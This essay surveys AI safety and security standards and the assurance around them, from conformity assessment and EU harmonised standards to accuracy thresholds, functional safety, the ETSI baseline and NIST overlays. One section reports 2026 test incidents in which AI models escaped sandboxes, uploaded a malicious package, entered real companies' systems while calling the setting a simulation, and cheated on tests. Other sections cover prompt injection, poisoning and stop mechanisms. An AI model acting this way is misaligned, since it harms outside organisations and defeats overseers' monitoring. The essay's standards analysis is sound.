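# Safety and security standards for AI systems: what a proportionate assurance regime would require

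## What are standards and assurance, and how do they work together?

A standard is an agreed document that sets requirements or methods others can check against. Assurance is the work of using evidence to give other people justified confidence that a claim about a system or organisation is true. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term to accountancy and divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the results and communicating them to the people who rely on it.

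Suppose a software company tells a hospital that it has tested its product thoroughly. The hospital can't do much with that claim unless it knows which patients the company tested the product on and how many errors it allowed. A standard settles such questions in advance, so the hospital can read the test report without having to judge the company's method. The UK government puts this a little too strongly when it says "Without standards we have advice, not assurance", since a careful expert can produce good evidence about a system that no standard covers. But such evidence is hard to compare. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that without standards every provider would have to invent its own proof of adequacy, and every assessor would have to start from scratch with each one.

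Four systems serve as examples from here on. A spam filter sorts incoming email and at worst hides a message that someone needed. A retailer's support chatbot answers customers, looks up their orders and may promise them things the shop never offered. A hospital triage tool ranks emergency patients by urgency, and its errors can delay treatment for someone who is dying. The fourth is a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. It works as an agent, writing and running code, using other software and taking many steps towards a goal with little supervision. The maker of the spam filter can list nearly everything the filter will ever do, but nobody can do that for the frontier model.

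### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by a system's failures, behaviour or foreseeable misuse. Security is the protection of a system, its data and its model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from deliberate attack.

*prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, defines harm to include injury, damage to property or the environment, and interference with people's fundamental rights. Harm may be psychological or economic. The draft defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

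A system can be secure without being safe, and vice versa. The triage tool could run on a locked-down hospital network, with every access logged and no break-in on record, and still harm patients because its developer trained it mostly on the records of men and it ranks women with heart attacks too low. A chatbot could give correct answers, refuse what it should refuse and harm no one, yet be insecure because its record of customer conversations is on a server with a default password.

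The separation may not last, because the customers suffer once somebody finds that server. The dependence is tighter with the frontier model, because many of a developer's safeguards, such as request filters and account monitoring, run outside the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without these safeguards, so the developer's evidence about them no longer applies to the stolen copy.

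The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Under the amendment, a high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The maker still has to show separately that the system is accurate.

### Four kinds of standard

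The UK government sorts AI standards into five kinds. Three bear directly on assurance, while the other two, shared vocabularies and technical interfaces, are mostly background. Standards for assessors, which the government's list omits, also bear directly on assurance.

A management-system standard governs how an organisation runs itself, including who is responsible for what, how staff handle risks and which records they keep. The best-known AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO describes it as the first international standard for an AI management system, for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. Because the standard covers how the organisation is run, a retailer could follow it faithfully and still have a chatbot that invents a refund policy, although the retailer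 should then have a procedure for noticing and correcting the mistake.

Product standards set what a system must achieve, and AI has few of them. The nearest example is the accuracy specifications for AI systems that the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies to write, along with others for robustness and cybersecurity. Bisconti and Galisai argue that even these cannot set a single threshold that makes sense in every sector, because a miss rate that people accept in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the measurements and sector profiles set the numbers. A profile for triage would set a minimum sensitivity (the share of urgent patients whom the tool flags as urgent) and a minimum specificity (the share of non-urgent patients whom it leaves unflagged).

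Test-method standards describe how to measure a property, but not how good the result has to be. This matters to buyers because two vendors can measure bias in the same way and report it honestly, even though one product is far more biased than the other. For bias testing, the UK government cites ISO/IEC TR 24027. It also lists this document under product requirements, probably because there were few AI product standards to choose from in 2024.

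Finally, some standards apply to the organisations that do the checking. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, because auditors of AI need specialised knowledge and clear rules of their own (ISO, 2025).

### Conformity assessment, certification and accreditation

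The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and notes that the result can also be negative (ISO/IEC, 2020). Somebody selects what to examine, then tests, inspects or audits it. The work is reviewed for adequacy before a decision is made on whether the requirements are met. If the decision is favourable, a written statement of conformity is issued.

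Who does this work matters a good deal, and the vocabulary for it is more exact than everyday speech:

- The first party is whoever provides the system, or is itself the thing under assessment. A consultant whom the company hires and controls still counts as first party.
- A second party has a user's interest in the result. The hospital that buys the triage tool is one. ISO/IEC also put consumer organisations here, and regulators who enforce product law on the public's behalf, which may surprise readers who think of a regulator as the neutral outsider.
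- A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest either. Third-party assessment means assessment by such a body.

A declaration is a first party's statement that its own product conforms, and certification is the same kind of statement from a third party. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial. If the retailer wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a certification body audits the retailer, and an accreditation body assesses the certification body using ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. IEC (2025) classes the certification body's role as a third-party activity. A retailer that advertises itself as "accredited to ISO/IEC 42001" has confused accreditation with certification.

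ISO/IEC say that a statement of conformity conveys assurance but does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. Such statements have legal force only when a legislature attaches a consequence to the standard, as the EU has done.

### One requirement, from law to decision

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as the triage tool, to be suitably accurate, but it deliberately gives no figure. EU product laws set "essential requirements", which specify the result a maker must achieve and leave the technical means open.

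To fill the gap, the Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. Bisconti and Galisai describe the steps from drafting to citation. The drafters use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The Z annex maps the standard's clauses to provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping. National standards bodies comment and vote. The Commission then reviews the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law is called a harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first one for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026. The standard became applicable in October after the Commission cited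 it, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation.

Citation gives a harmonised standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission explains this as a shift in the burden of proof. The provider no longer has to defend its whole method, and a public authority that doubts the system has to show that it does not conform. The provider must still comply with the law, and the authority can still prove a breach. In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission limits the presumption to the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 "covered by those standards or parts thereof", so following a standard on accuracy creates no presumption that a provider meets the requirements on human oversight.

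Certification to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is no substitute for meeting the Act's requirements. The Commission asked for a new quality-management standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match what the Act demands of providers. The draft of that standard, EN 18286, defines "quality" as fulfilling regulatory requirements, whereas the definition in ISO 9001, the general quality standard used across industry, includes customers' expectations.

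Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. Under CEN-CENELEC's draft, the triage provider may meet each essential requirement through a cited harmonised standard, "common specifications" that the Commission has adopted, another standard, or its own technical solution. In the first two cases, it records which requirements it has covered that way. If it uses another standard or its own solution, it must also justify the choice and supply objective evidence that the requirement is met.

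Suppose a cited accuracy standard requires a sensitivity of at least 95%, with the lower end of the confidence interval also at or above 95%. (These numbers are invented.) The provider runs the tool on the records of 500 urgent patients. The tool flags 485 of them, a sensitivity of 97%, with a confidence interval of roughly 95.1% to 98.3%. As assurance evidence, the provider files the test report, the description of the data and a table that links each piece of evidence to the article it supports.

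The file then goes to an assessor. Software that ranks patients will usually be a medical device under EU law, and emergency triage is also on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the EU's 2026 amendment, the provider of a product covered in both ways follows the product law's procedure, and that assessment includes the AI Act's requirements. If the procedure requires a third-party assessor, that assessor is a notified body, an organization that a national authority has designated to do these assessments. The notified body checks that the standard covers the requirement, that the provider followed the method, and that the result meets the required threshold, as it does in this example.

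But suppose 60 of the 500 patients were over 85, and the tool flagged only 52 of them, about 87%. The tool fails if the standard sets the threshold for each age group. If the standard sets only an overall threshold, the tool passes on this point, and the assessor has to identify the weakness under another requirement, such as risk management. Because the assessor judges the tool against the text of the requirement, whoever drafted that text made much of the decision years earlier.

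Standards can also affect whether a product needs third-party assessment. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer avoid it by applying harmonised standards. For a product that is also a high-risk AI system, the amendment allows this only if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems. If neither covers one of those requirements, the manufacturer may therefore need assessment by a notified body.

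The standards in preparation concern high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, including frontier models, the European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

### Risk level and assurance level

A risk level classifies a system by the harm it could do, while an assurance level describes how much confidence an assessment gives. People often confuse the two, perhaps because both tend to be labelled "low" and "high".

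The AI Act's classes describe risk, not assurance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the Act as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Neither scale measures how thoroughly anyone has examined the system or model. If a laboratory spent a year examining a spam filter, the filter would be a low-risk system with a very high level of assurance. The triage tool would be a high-risk system with almost no assurance if its vendor sold it with only a two-page declaration to support it.

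The law also keeps the two separate. Under the 2026 amendment, a manufacturer that builds high-risk AI into a product to keep people safe needs an independent third-party assessment only if the law covering that product requires one.

Merging the scales leads to mistakes in both directions. "High-risk" describes what is at stake if a system goes wrong, but some readers take it as a verdict that the system is bad. Others take a certificate as a sign that the stakes are low. A thorough assessment may establish with great confidence that a system is dangerous, and even a favourable one leaves the system unchanged unless the developer fixes something during the process. It is widely agreed that scrutiny should increase with risk, and the UK government advises a smaller range of techniques for low-risk uses and a more robust combination for high-risk ones. Neither point settles how much more scrutiny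 the hospital should demand than the retailer, or who should pay for it.

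## Which safety properties of an AI system can a standard specify?

A standard can specify a safety property well if two competent testers who check the same system would reach the same verdict. "The chatbot shall be safe" does not meet this criterion, because each tester would have to decide what counts as harm and how much is too much. A testable requirement states the test conditions, what to measure and which result is a pass. At least six safety properties can take this form, though some fit it much better than others. The numbers in the example requirements are invented.

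### Accuracy and robustness

In machine learning, accuracy is the share of a model's predictions that are correct. The AI Act uses the word more broadly. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), the European Commission told the standards bodies to interpret accuracy as a system's capability to perform its intended task. The machine-learning measure can be very misleading, as in the paper's example of a skin-cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never reported it could score about as well across the general population.

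A useful accuracy requirement therefore limits each kind of error separately. For the spam filter, the first clause could read, "On a random sample of 10,000 legitimate messages from the past six months, the filter shall hide no more than ten." A second clause would limit the spam it lets through, since a filter that hides nothing would pass the first.

Poor test data can make a well-written limit ineffective. If one patient's records are in both the training data and the test data, the test partly measures how well the triage tool has memorised that patient. The mix of patients also matters, but matching it to the real population on sex, age and ethnicity together takes a very large data set. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that imperfectly matched data often match the population on each trait but not on combinations of traits, which can hide poor results for black women, for example.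 So the requirement should also specify how the provider selects test patients and which groups it reports results for.

A system is robust if it still performs well when the input is damaged, incomplete or unlike the training data. (Deliberate attacks fall under security.) For the triage tool, a tester could delete one vital sign from each record, or enter a temperature in Fahrenheit where the form expects Celsius. The standard might then require that sensitivity fall by no more than two percentage points, and that any records the tool declines to rank be counted separately. Drafters can only list the disturbances they have thought of, so a sensible standard would also require the provider to add new ones to the test as hospitals report them.

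### Fallback, oversight and stopping

A standard can specify what must happen when a system fails. For example, it can require that if the triage tool produces no ranking within five seconds, the screen shall read "not ranked" and the patient shall go straight to a nurse for assessment. A tester can disconnect the network, feed in damaged records and time the response. Fallback behaviour is probably the easiest of the six properties to test, because the correct behaviour is known in advance. It doesn't protect against a confident wrong ranking, which doesn't trigger the fallback.

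Human oversight is harder to specify. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make effective oversight possible, and a tester can easily confirm that the triage screen has an override button. But a nurse who sees 200 rankings in a shift, nearly all of them sensible, may stop looking for the bad ones. A better requirement is that, in a simulated shift, nurses using the tool shall correct at least 80% of the planted errors that would delay an urgent patient. This test costs far more than checking for a button, and the result depends on the hospital's staffing and training as well as the product.

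For the frontier model, the operator must also be able to stop the agent while it is working. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's database may cause more damage than one that finishes, so the requirement must define a safe stop. It could require that, within ten seconds of the operator's command, the agent and every program it has started stop acting, its access keys stop working, and the operator receive a list of unfinished steps. The tester should give the command at awkward moments, including when the agent is about to complete its task.

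### Misuse and the limits of an agent's task

A requirement on misuse has to specify which harmful requests it covers, how much effort the testers make, and how much success by the testers means the system fails. This testing is a form of red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. For the frontier model, the requirement could be that three security specialists, each working for 40 hours with an ordinary customer's access, fail to obtain a working program that disables a water plant's controls. The model would also have to answer at least 95% of a set of harmless questions about defending such plants, because otherwise a model that refused everything would pass.

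Two laboratories could both test misuse resistance properly and reach different results because one hired better specialists. A pass means that the testers failed to get past the safeguards in the time they had, and someone may publish a new way to do so the following week. Misuse resistance therefore only loosely meets the condition that two testers should reach the same result, although a standard can reduce the variation by fixing the testers' qualifications, access and hours.

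The sixth property, staying within an authorised task, is hardly an issue for a spam filter, which can only sort mail. An agent chooses its own steps, and some may lead it to systems that nobody meant it to touch. The operator first has to list the computers and accounts the agent may use. The standard could then require the agent to make no attempt to access anything else in 500 test tasks, including 100 that are impossible to complete within the list, and to report that it cannot finish those 100. The impossible tasks matter most, since an agent with a permitted route to its goal has little reason to leave the list. The tester should judge the result from network records, because the agent's report of its actions may be wrong.

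### Why functional safety fits learned systems badly

Engineers have long had a discipline, called functional safety, for machinery that can hurt people. It covers the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as a light curtain that stops a metal press when a hand crosses it. In the classical method, engineers write a specification of what the protective function must do, trace each requirement through the design and the code to a test, and treat any mismatch as a fault to correct.

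ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually cited as TR 5469, explains why this method is hard to apply to machine learning. Development is "less specification-driven", because the training data largely determine how the system behaves. Nobody can write a complete rule for which patients are urgent, and a developer who could would have little need for machine learning. If tests show that the triage tool ranks women with heart attacks too low, the developer has no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can add records and retrain the tool, but this may also change how it ranks other patients, so the earlier test results no longer establish how it treats them. A tool that keeps learning after its release also drifts away from the version that was tested.

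ISO/IEC note that some functional safety standards have forbidden AI outright. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) says that conventional standards have traditionally failed to address the distinctive features of learned software.

TR 5469 sorts AI technologies by how far existing standards can apply to them. If a known scientific relationship connects the inputs to the output, developers can check the model against it and use the methods in those standards. If there is no such relationship, they choose the properties that matter for the application and derive acceptance criteria for each of three stages in building and running the system.

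The report also covers designs that put conventional protection around a learned component. One supervises the system to keep its behaviour within safe limits, and another switches to a fallback when it detects trouble. In the hospital, a simple rule could send every patient with a dangerously low oxygen reading to the front of the queue, whatever the triage tool's ranking. Engineers can specify and verify that rule with classical methods. But it protects only against dangers that someone can state in advance, so it will not catch a heart attack with unusual symptoms, the sort of case that made a learned tool attractive.

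TR 5469 describes methods but does not set requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to set them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for the first part, says developers are to use that part together with the functional safety standards they already follow. BSI, the British standards body, adds that it covers how security threats can affect safety. The series was still in preparation in 2026. The project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* shows that comments on a committee draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed that April.

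ISO/PAS 8800, published as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), covers AI in cars. It extends ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, to deal with malfunctions, and ISO 21448 to deal with functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in a system that has not broken down. For example, a camera system may work as built but be unable to recognise an overturned lorry. ISO says that AI's uses are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would bring the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) down to an acceptable level. Each project must instead make its own argument, with evidence, that its AI is safe enough. This gives the developer more freedom than a classical standard, but the assessor has to judge an argument where they might once have compared a result with a number.

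### Who decides how many missed emergencies are acceptable?

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that standards will mostly leave the choice of thresholds to providers and, in the end, to the authorities that enforce the law. They divide an accuracy assessment into four choices: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and what result to accept. Each involves a judgement about whose harm matters and how much. European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value, the uses of AI differ widely, and scientists don't agree on tolerable error rates. The researchers therefore expect the accuracy standard to prescribe procedures, and conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work".

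The Act's own rules for high-risk systems also mostly concern process or paperwork. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) broke these rules into 87 requirements, which four raters with backgrounds in AI then classified. Only a minority directly address a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. The others include a duty to put the provider's contact details in the instructions.

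The triage tool shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, 100 of them urgent, and the provider can adjust how readily the tool flags patients.

| Setting | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | 270 | 72.7% |
| Strict | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Flags nobody | 100 | 0 | 90% |

The strict setting has the same overall accuracy as a tool that flags nobody, so accuracy is no guide here. Suppose one missed emergency is as bad as U false alarms. The harm is then 3U + 270 at the cautious setting and 10U + 90 at the strict one, so the cautious setting is better if U is above roughly 26. Medical knowledge can inform the choice of U, but testing the tool cannot determine it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a weight of this kind and point out that weighing a patient's death against a health system's efficiency is itself ethically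 controversial.

The answer also depends on the hospital and on the tool's role. With 270 false alarms, some real emergencies will wait behind people who could safely have waited. A hospital with spare staff can handle the longer queue, but in a crowded one it may harm more patients than the cautious setting saves. If the tool replaces the nurse's judgement, it should presumably do at least as well as the nurse, though that leaves open whether to compare it with the average nurse or the best one. A weaker tool might be good enough as a second check on patients a nurse has already seen.

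A standard can still require the provider to state and justify its choice. The AI Act's documentation rules already do this in part, requiring providers to list their accuracy measures, explain why these suit the system and report the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups. But neither the Act nor existing standards prescribe the form of the justification, so a provider could comply with a paragraph of generalities.

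A stricter requirement would make the provider report missed emergencies and false alarms at several settings, recommend one of those settings, and state how many false alarms it treats as equal to one missed emergency. An assessor can then check whether the recommendation fits that number. If a provider equates 10 false alarms with one missed emergency but recommends the cautious setting, it has contradicted itself, because the strict setting does less harm by that measure. The assessor can't show that 10 is the wrong number, but the hospital can see it and dispute it before buying.

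Some industries set numerical limits on failures. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026), a Chinese state-media report, describes a new international project, led by China, on AI safety in cars. In it, Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says that a self-driving system may fail at most once in 10,000 operating hours, and that the standard's drafters must divide this figure among the AI subsystems. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, could then have a failure every ten days, so how strict this limit is depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Aviation also sets numerical objectives for a whole aircraft and passes them down to its parts, though until now only to hardware. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) offers a first method for turning such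 objectives into performance requirements for a learned component.

These cases weaken the claim that thresholds cannot work, at least for narrow uses. Once someone with the authority has decided how much risk is tolerable in a car or an aircraft, engineers can derive much of the rest. The claim is strongest against a general standard that must cover triage, hiring and border control together. For emergency triage, a health authority could set a minimum sensitivity, as the sector profiles proposed by Bisconti and Galisai would, and let hospitals choose their settings above it.

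### The 2026 test-environment incidents

The requirement that an agent stay within its authorised task faced a serious challenge in 2026, when several developers disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic described four such incidents involving four versions of its Claude models. Each model had to find secret information on a fictional target machine. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None was told which systems it was allowed to touch.

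In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used access details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real.

Other developers had similar trouble. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during a test by the security firm Irregular, and reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Kitson, 2026) reports Google's explanation that the model guessed login details for websites it took to be part of the test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) quotes a statement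 in which Meta also blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular. OpenAI's agent, by contrast, found its own way to the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and OpenAI's models went on to break into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on their test.

A standard could require the tester to confirm from inside the test environment, before and during every run, that no outside address is reachable. This requirement would have covered the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases, and Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened with proper isolation. OpenAI's environment might have passed such a check at the start, since nobody knew of the flaw, so the check has to continue throughout the run and cut the connection if an outside address becomes reachable. Isolation would not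 have helped in an incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The model then took unauthorised actions.

A standard needs the requirement to stay within the task to cover that case. Anthropic's experiments suggest that written limits would help with some models more than others. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 continued even when they made the signs of a real network clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of its incident, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the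 time. Two newer models were willing to do so about 30% of the time, which would still fail a requirement that allows no attempts. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

Monitoring would have limited the damage. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, said she was taken aback by how long the developers took to notice. One of Anthropic's incidents dates from January 2026, and the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch this behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated.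 A standard should therefore require monitors to check the agent's actions against its limits and stop the run when it crosses them.

All these incidents happened in testing, before any customer was involved, and in Anthropic's case with some safeguards deliberately switched off. A product standard that applies from the day of sale would not have covered them, so the duties have to fall on the developer and its testing contractors. Anthropic has since set conditions for outside partners that run its unreleased models without safeguards. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose such incidents.

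### Harms that appear only across many users

All six properties concern what a system does in a particular case, but some harms become visible only across many cases. Suppose the triage tool ranks patients with a rare condition slightly too low. A single hospital might see one resulting delay a year and attribute it to chance. If 300 hospitals use the tool, that adds up to 300 delayed patients a year, but only someone who pools the hospitals' records will notice. A standard can at least require the provider to collect and compare those records.

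Dependence on chatbots is much harder to write into a requirement. Some people who talk to a general-purpose model every day may gradually see less of their friends, or lose the habit of making decisions alone. Every reply may be accurate and polite, so a tester who reads the conversations will find nothing wrong. Any evidence would come from comparing how users and similar people who don't use chatbots change over months, which is impossible before a product has users. Even after release, cause and effect are difficult to separate, because lonely people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. If someone uses several companies' chatbots, it is also hard to tell which product is at fault.

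Standards also differ in how they define harm. TR 5469 counts injury, damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment, a definition better suited to a metal press than to a companion chatbot. The draft European standard on quality management includes psychological harm, which could cover dependence, but someone would still have to decide how much dependence is too much.

Drafters can restrict features that they suspect of encouraging dependence. For example, a standard could prohibit a chatbot from sending messages meant to bring back a user who has ended a conversation. A tester could check compliance in an afternoon, but would need a long study of real users to find out whether the rule reduced dependence.

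## Which security properties can a standard specify?

A safety test samples the conditions a system is likely to meet, but an attacker looks for a condition that nobody tested. A buyer can therefore learn little about security from an average error rate. A triage tool that ranks 99.9% of records correctly is still insecure if someone can choose which record it processes.

Security standards mostly use two other kinds of requirement. One specifies a control, such as encrypted storage, and an assessor can confirm that it is in place. The other specifies an attacker the system must withstand. This second kind is closer to what the buyer wants to know but much harder to verify.

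### Five things to protect

An attacker may target the training data, the model weights, the running service, the tools and accounts connected to it, or the users' data.

Data poisoning is the main threat to training data. An attacker adds malicious examples to the data so that the model learns something its developer didn't intend. The spam filter is exposed to this if it learns from users' reports, since spammers can open accounts and submit reports too. A standard can require the developer to check data before training, record where it came from, and keep an earlier version of the model to go back to.

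A frontier model's weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of a very expensive training run. A standard can require the developer to encrypt them, keep few copies and log everyone who uses them. But a rival can imitate a model without stealing its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes hostile distillation as increasing. One control is to limit how much each customer can ask.

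Attackers can manipulate the inputs to a running service. For example, they could make a change to a patient's record that is too small for a nurse to notice but alters the triage tool's ranking. A standard can require checks on incoming data and tests with inputs designed to fool the model.

Connected tools and accounts are exposed to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in an email, web page or other text it reads. A chatbot that can issue refunds is a more attractive target than one that only answers questions, so the basic control is to limit what the model can do. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker tampers with a software library or ready-made model that the developer gets from someone else. Developers can keep an inventory of these components and verify that each one is authentic.

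An AI system can leak user data through a badly protected database, as any software can, but also through the model's answers. A chatbot might show one customer another customer's order, or repeat personal details from its training data. A standard can require access checks that run outside the model and tests of whether the model's answers reveal private data.

### How much of this is new?

ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, already covers much of what a security standard for AI would need to specify, including access control, supplier checks, backups and incident response. Protecting a chatbot's conversation log with only a default password, for example, is a security failure that isn't specific to AI.

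*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, only five of which are specific to AI. The others include stolen passwords, bribed employees and break-ins. The list covers only theft and leaves out data poisoning and most prompt injection, so AI-specific attacks make up a larger share of the whole problem than five in 38. Ordinary weaknesses still cause much of the damage. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of the 2026 test incidents the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

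The new problems arise mainly because a model learns its behaviour. An engineer who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually repair the faulty code, but nobody can reliably find the effect of a poisoned training example by reading a model's weights. A language model also receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, which makes prompt injection possible. And someone can gradually copy a model's capabilities by training another model on its legitimate answers, a process called distillation.

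### The UK code and the ETSI baseline

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary addendum to its code for software in general. It has 13 principles in five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The design phase includes staff training and threat analysis, and the last phase covers the secure deletion of data and models.

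Each principle contains provisions that use "shall" and "should" as formal standards do, but the code is voluntary, so even a "shall" binds only organisations that choose to follow the code. It assigns most duties to developers, to "system operators" who put AI into use, and to "data custodians" who control the data. If a software firm builds a support chatbot and a retailer runs it, the firm is the developer and the retailer is the system operator. A retailer that builds and runs its own chatbot has both roles.

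The UK government wrote the code as the starting point for an international standard at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. ETSI published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that the 13 principles expanded to 72 trackable ones. In December 2025 the specification became a full European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Its provisions are still almost word for word those of the UK code.

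In its provision on poisoned data, ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover the poisoning only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. It also recommends recording each page's web address and the date and time it was copied. If researchers found that someone had tampered with a medical website for two weeks in March, a developer with these records could check whether it copied the site during those weeks. Without dates, it would have to suspect every copy. But because the address and date are only recommended, a developer could meet the requirement with a much vaguer description. The records also can't show what the model learned from the poisoned pages, however complete they are.

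Another provision requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash for each model component they give to others, so that recipients can detect tampering after training. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. The hospital's IT staff can compute the hash of the triage model they received and compare it with the published one. If the two match, the file is the one the developer released, provided an attacker couldn't also replace the published hash. A model trained on poisoned data also has a valid hash, so a match doesn't show that the model is sound.

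These two provisions are easy to check, but others are so loosely worded that two assessors might disagree about whether a system complies. Where weights could be confidential, developers must provide "proportionate protections", and competent people could disagree widely about what is proportionate for a frontier model. ETSI also requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", without specifying which attackers. Probably no language model meets that requirement if it is read literally. ETSI's separate specification on assessing conformance, TS 104 216, may narrow the disagreement.

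### NIST's unfinished overlays

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to AI through "overlays". NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls tailored to a particular use. An organisation that already follows the catalogue can use an overlay to see what it has to add or change for AI.

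NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* describes planned overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The triage tool would come under the predictive overlay and the support chatbot under the assistant overlay. A frontier model that acts as an agent would need at least the overlays for agents and developers.

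NIST's work on the control overlays is running late. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and planned a first public draft for early fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In January 2026 it issued *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline for the predictive overlay, and asked for comments by 13 February. That outline was still the latest document on the project's page after the page was updated on 20 October 2026. The update mainly changed the name, because a presidential order had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

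So NIST has made the most progress on the kind of system most like older software, and its project page lists no draft of the overlays for agents. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* does report that NIST has separately asked the public how to measure and improve agents' security. Organisations will be free to use all, some or none of the overlays' suggestions.

### Stolen weights and RAND's five levels

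Request filters and account monitoring run outside a frontier model, so a thief who copies its weights can run the model without them. RAND points out that the thief needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. In 2024 it put the computing cost at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), while reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The developer can't recall a stolen copy or correct a flaw in it. Any claim that safeguards have made the model safe therefore assumes that nobody will steal the weights.

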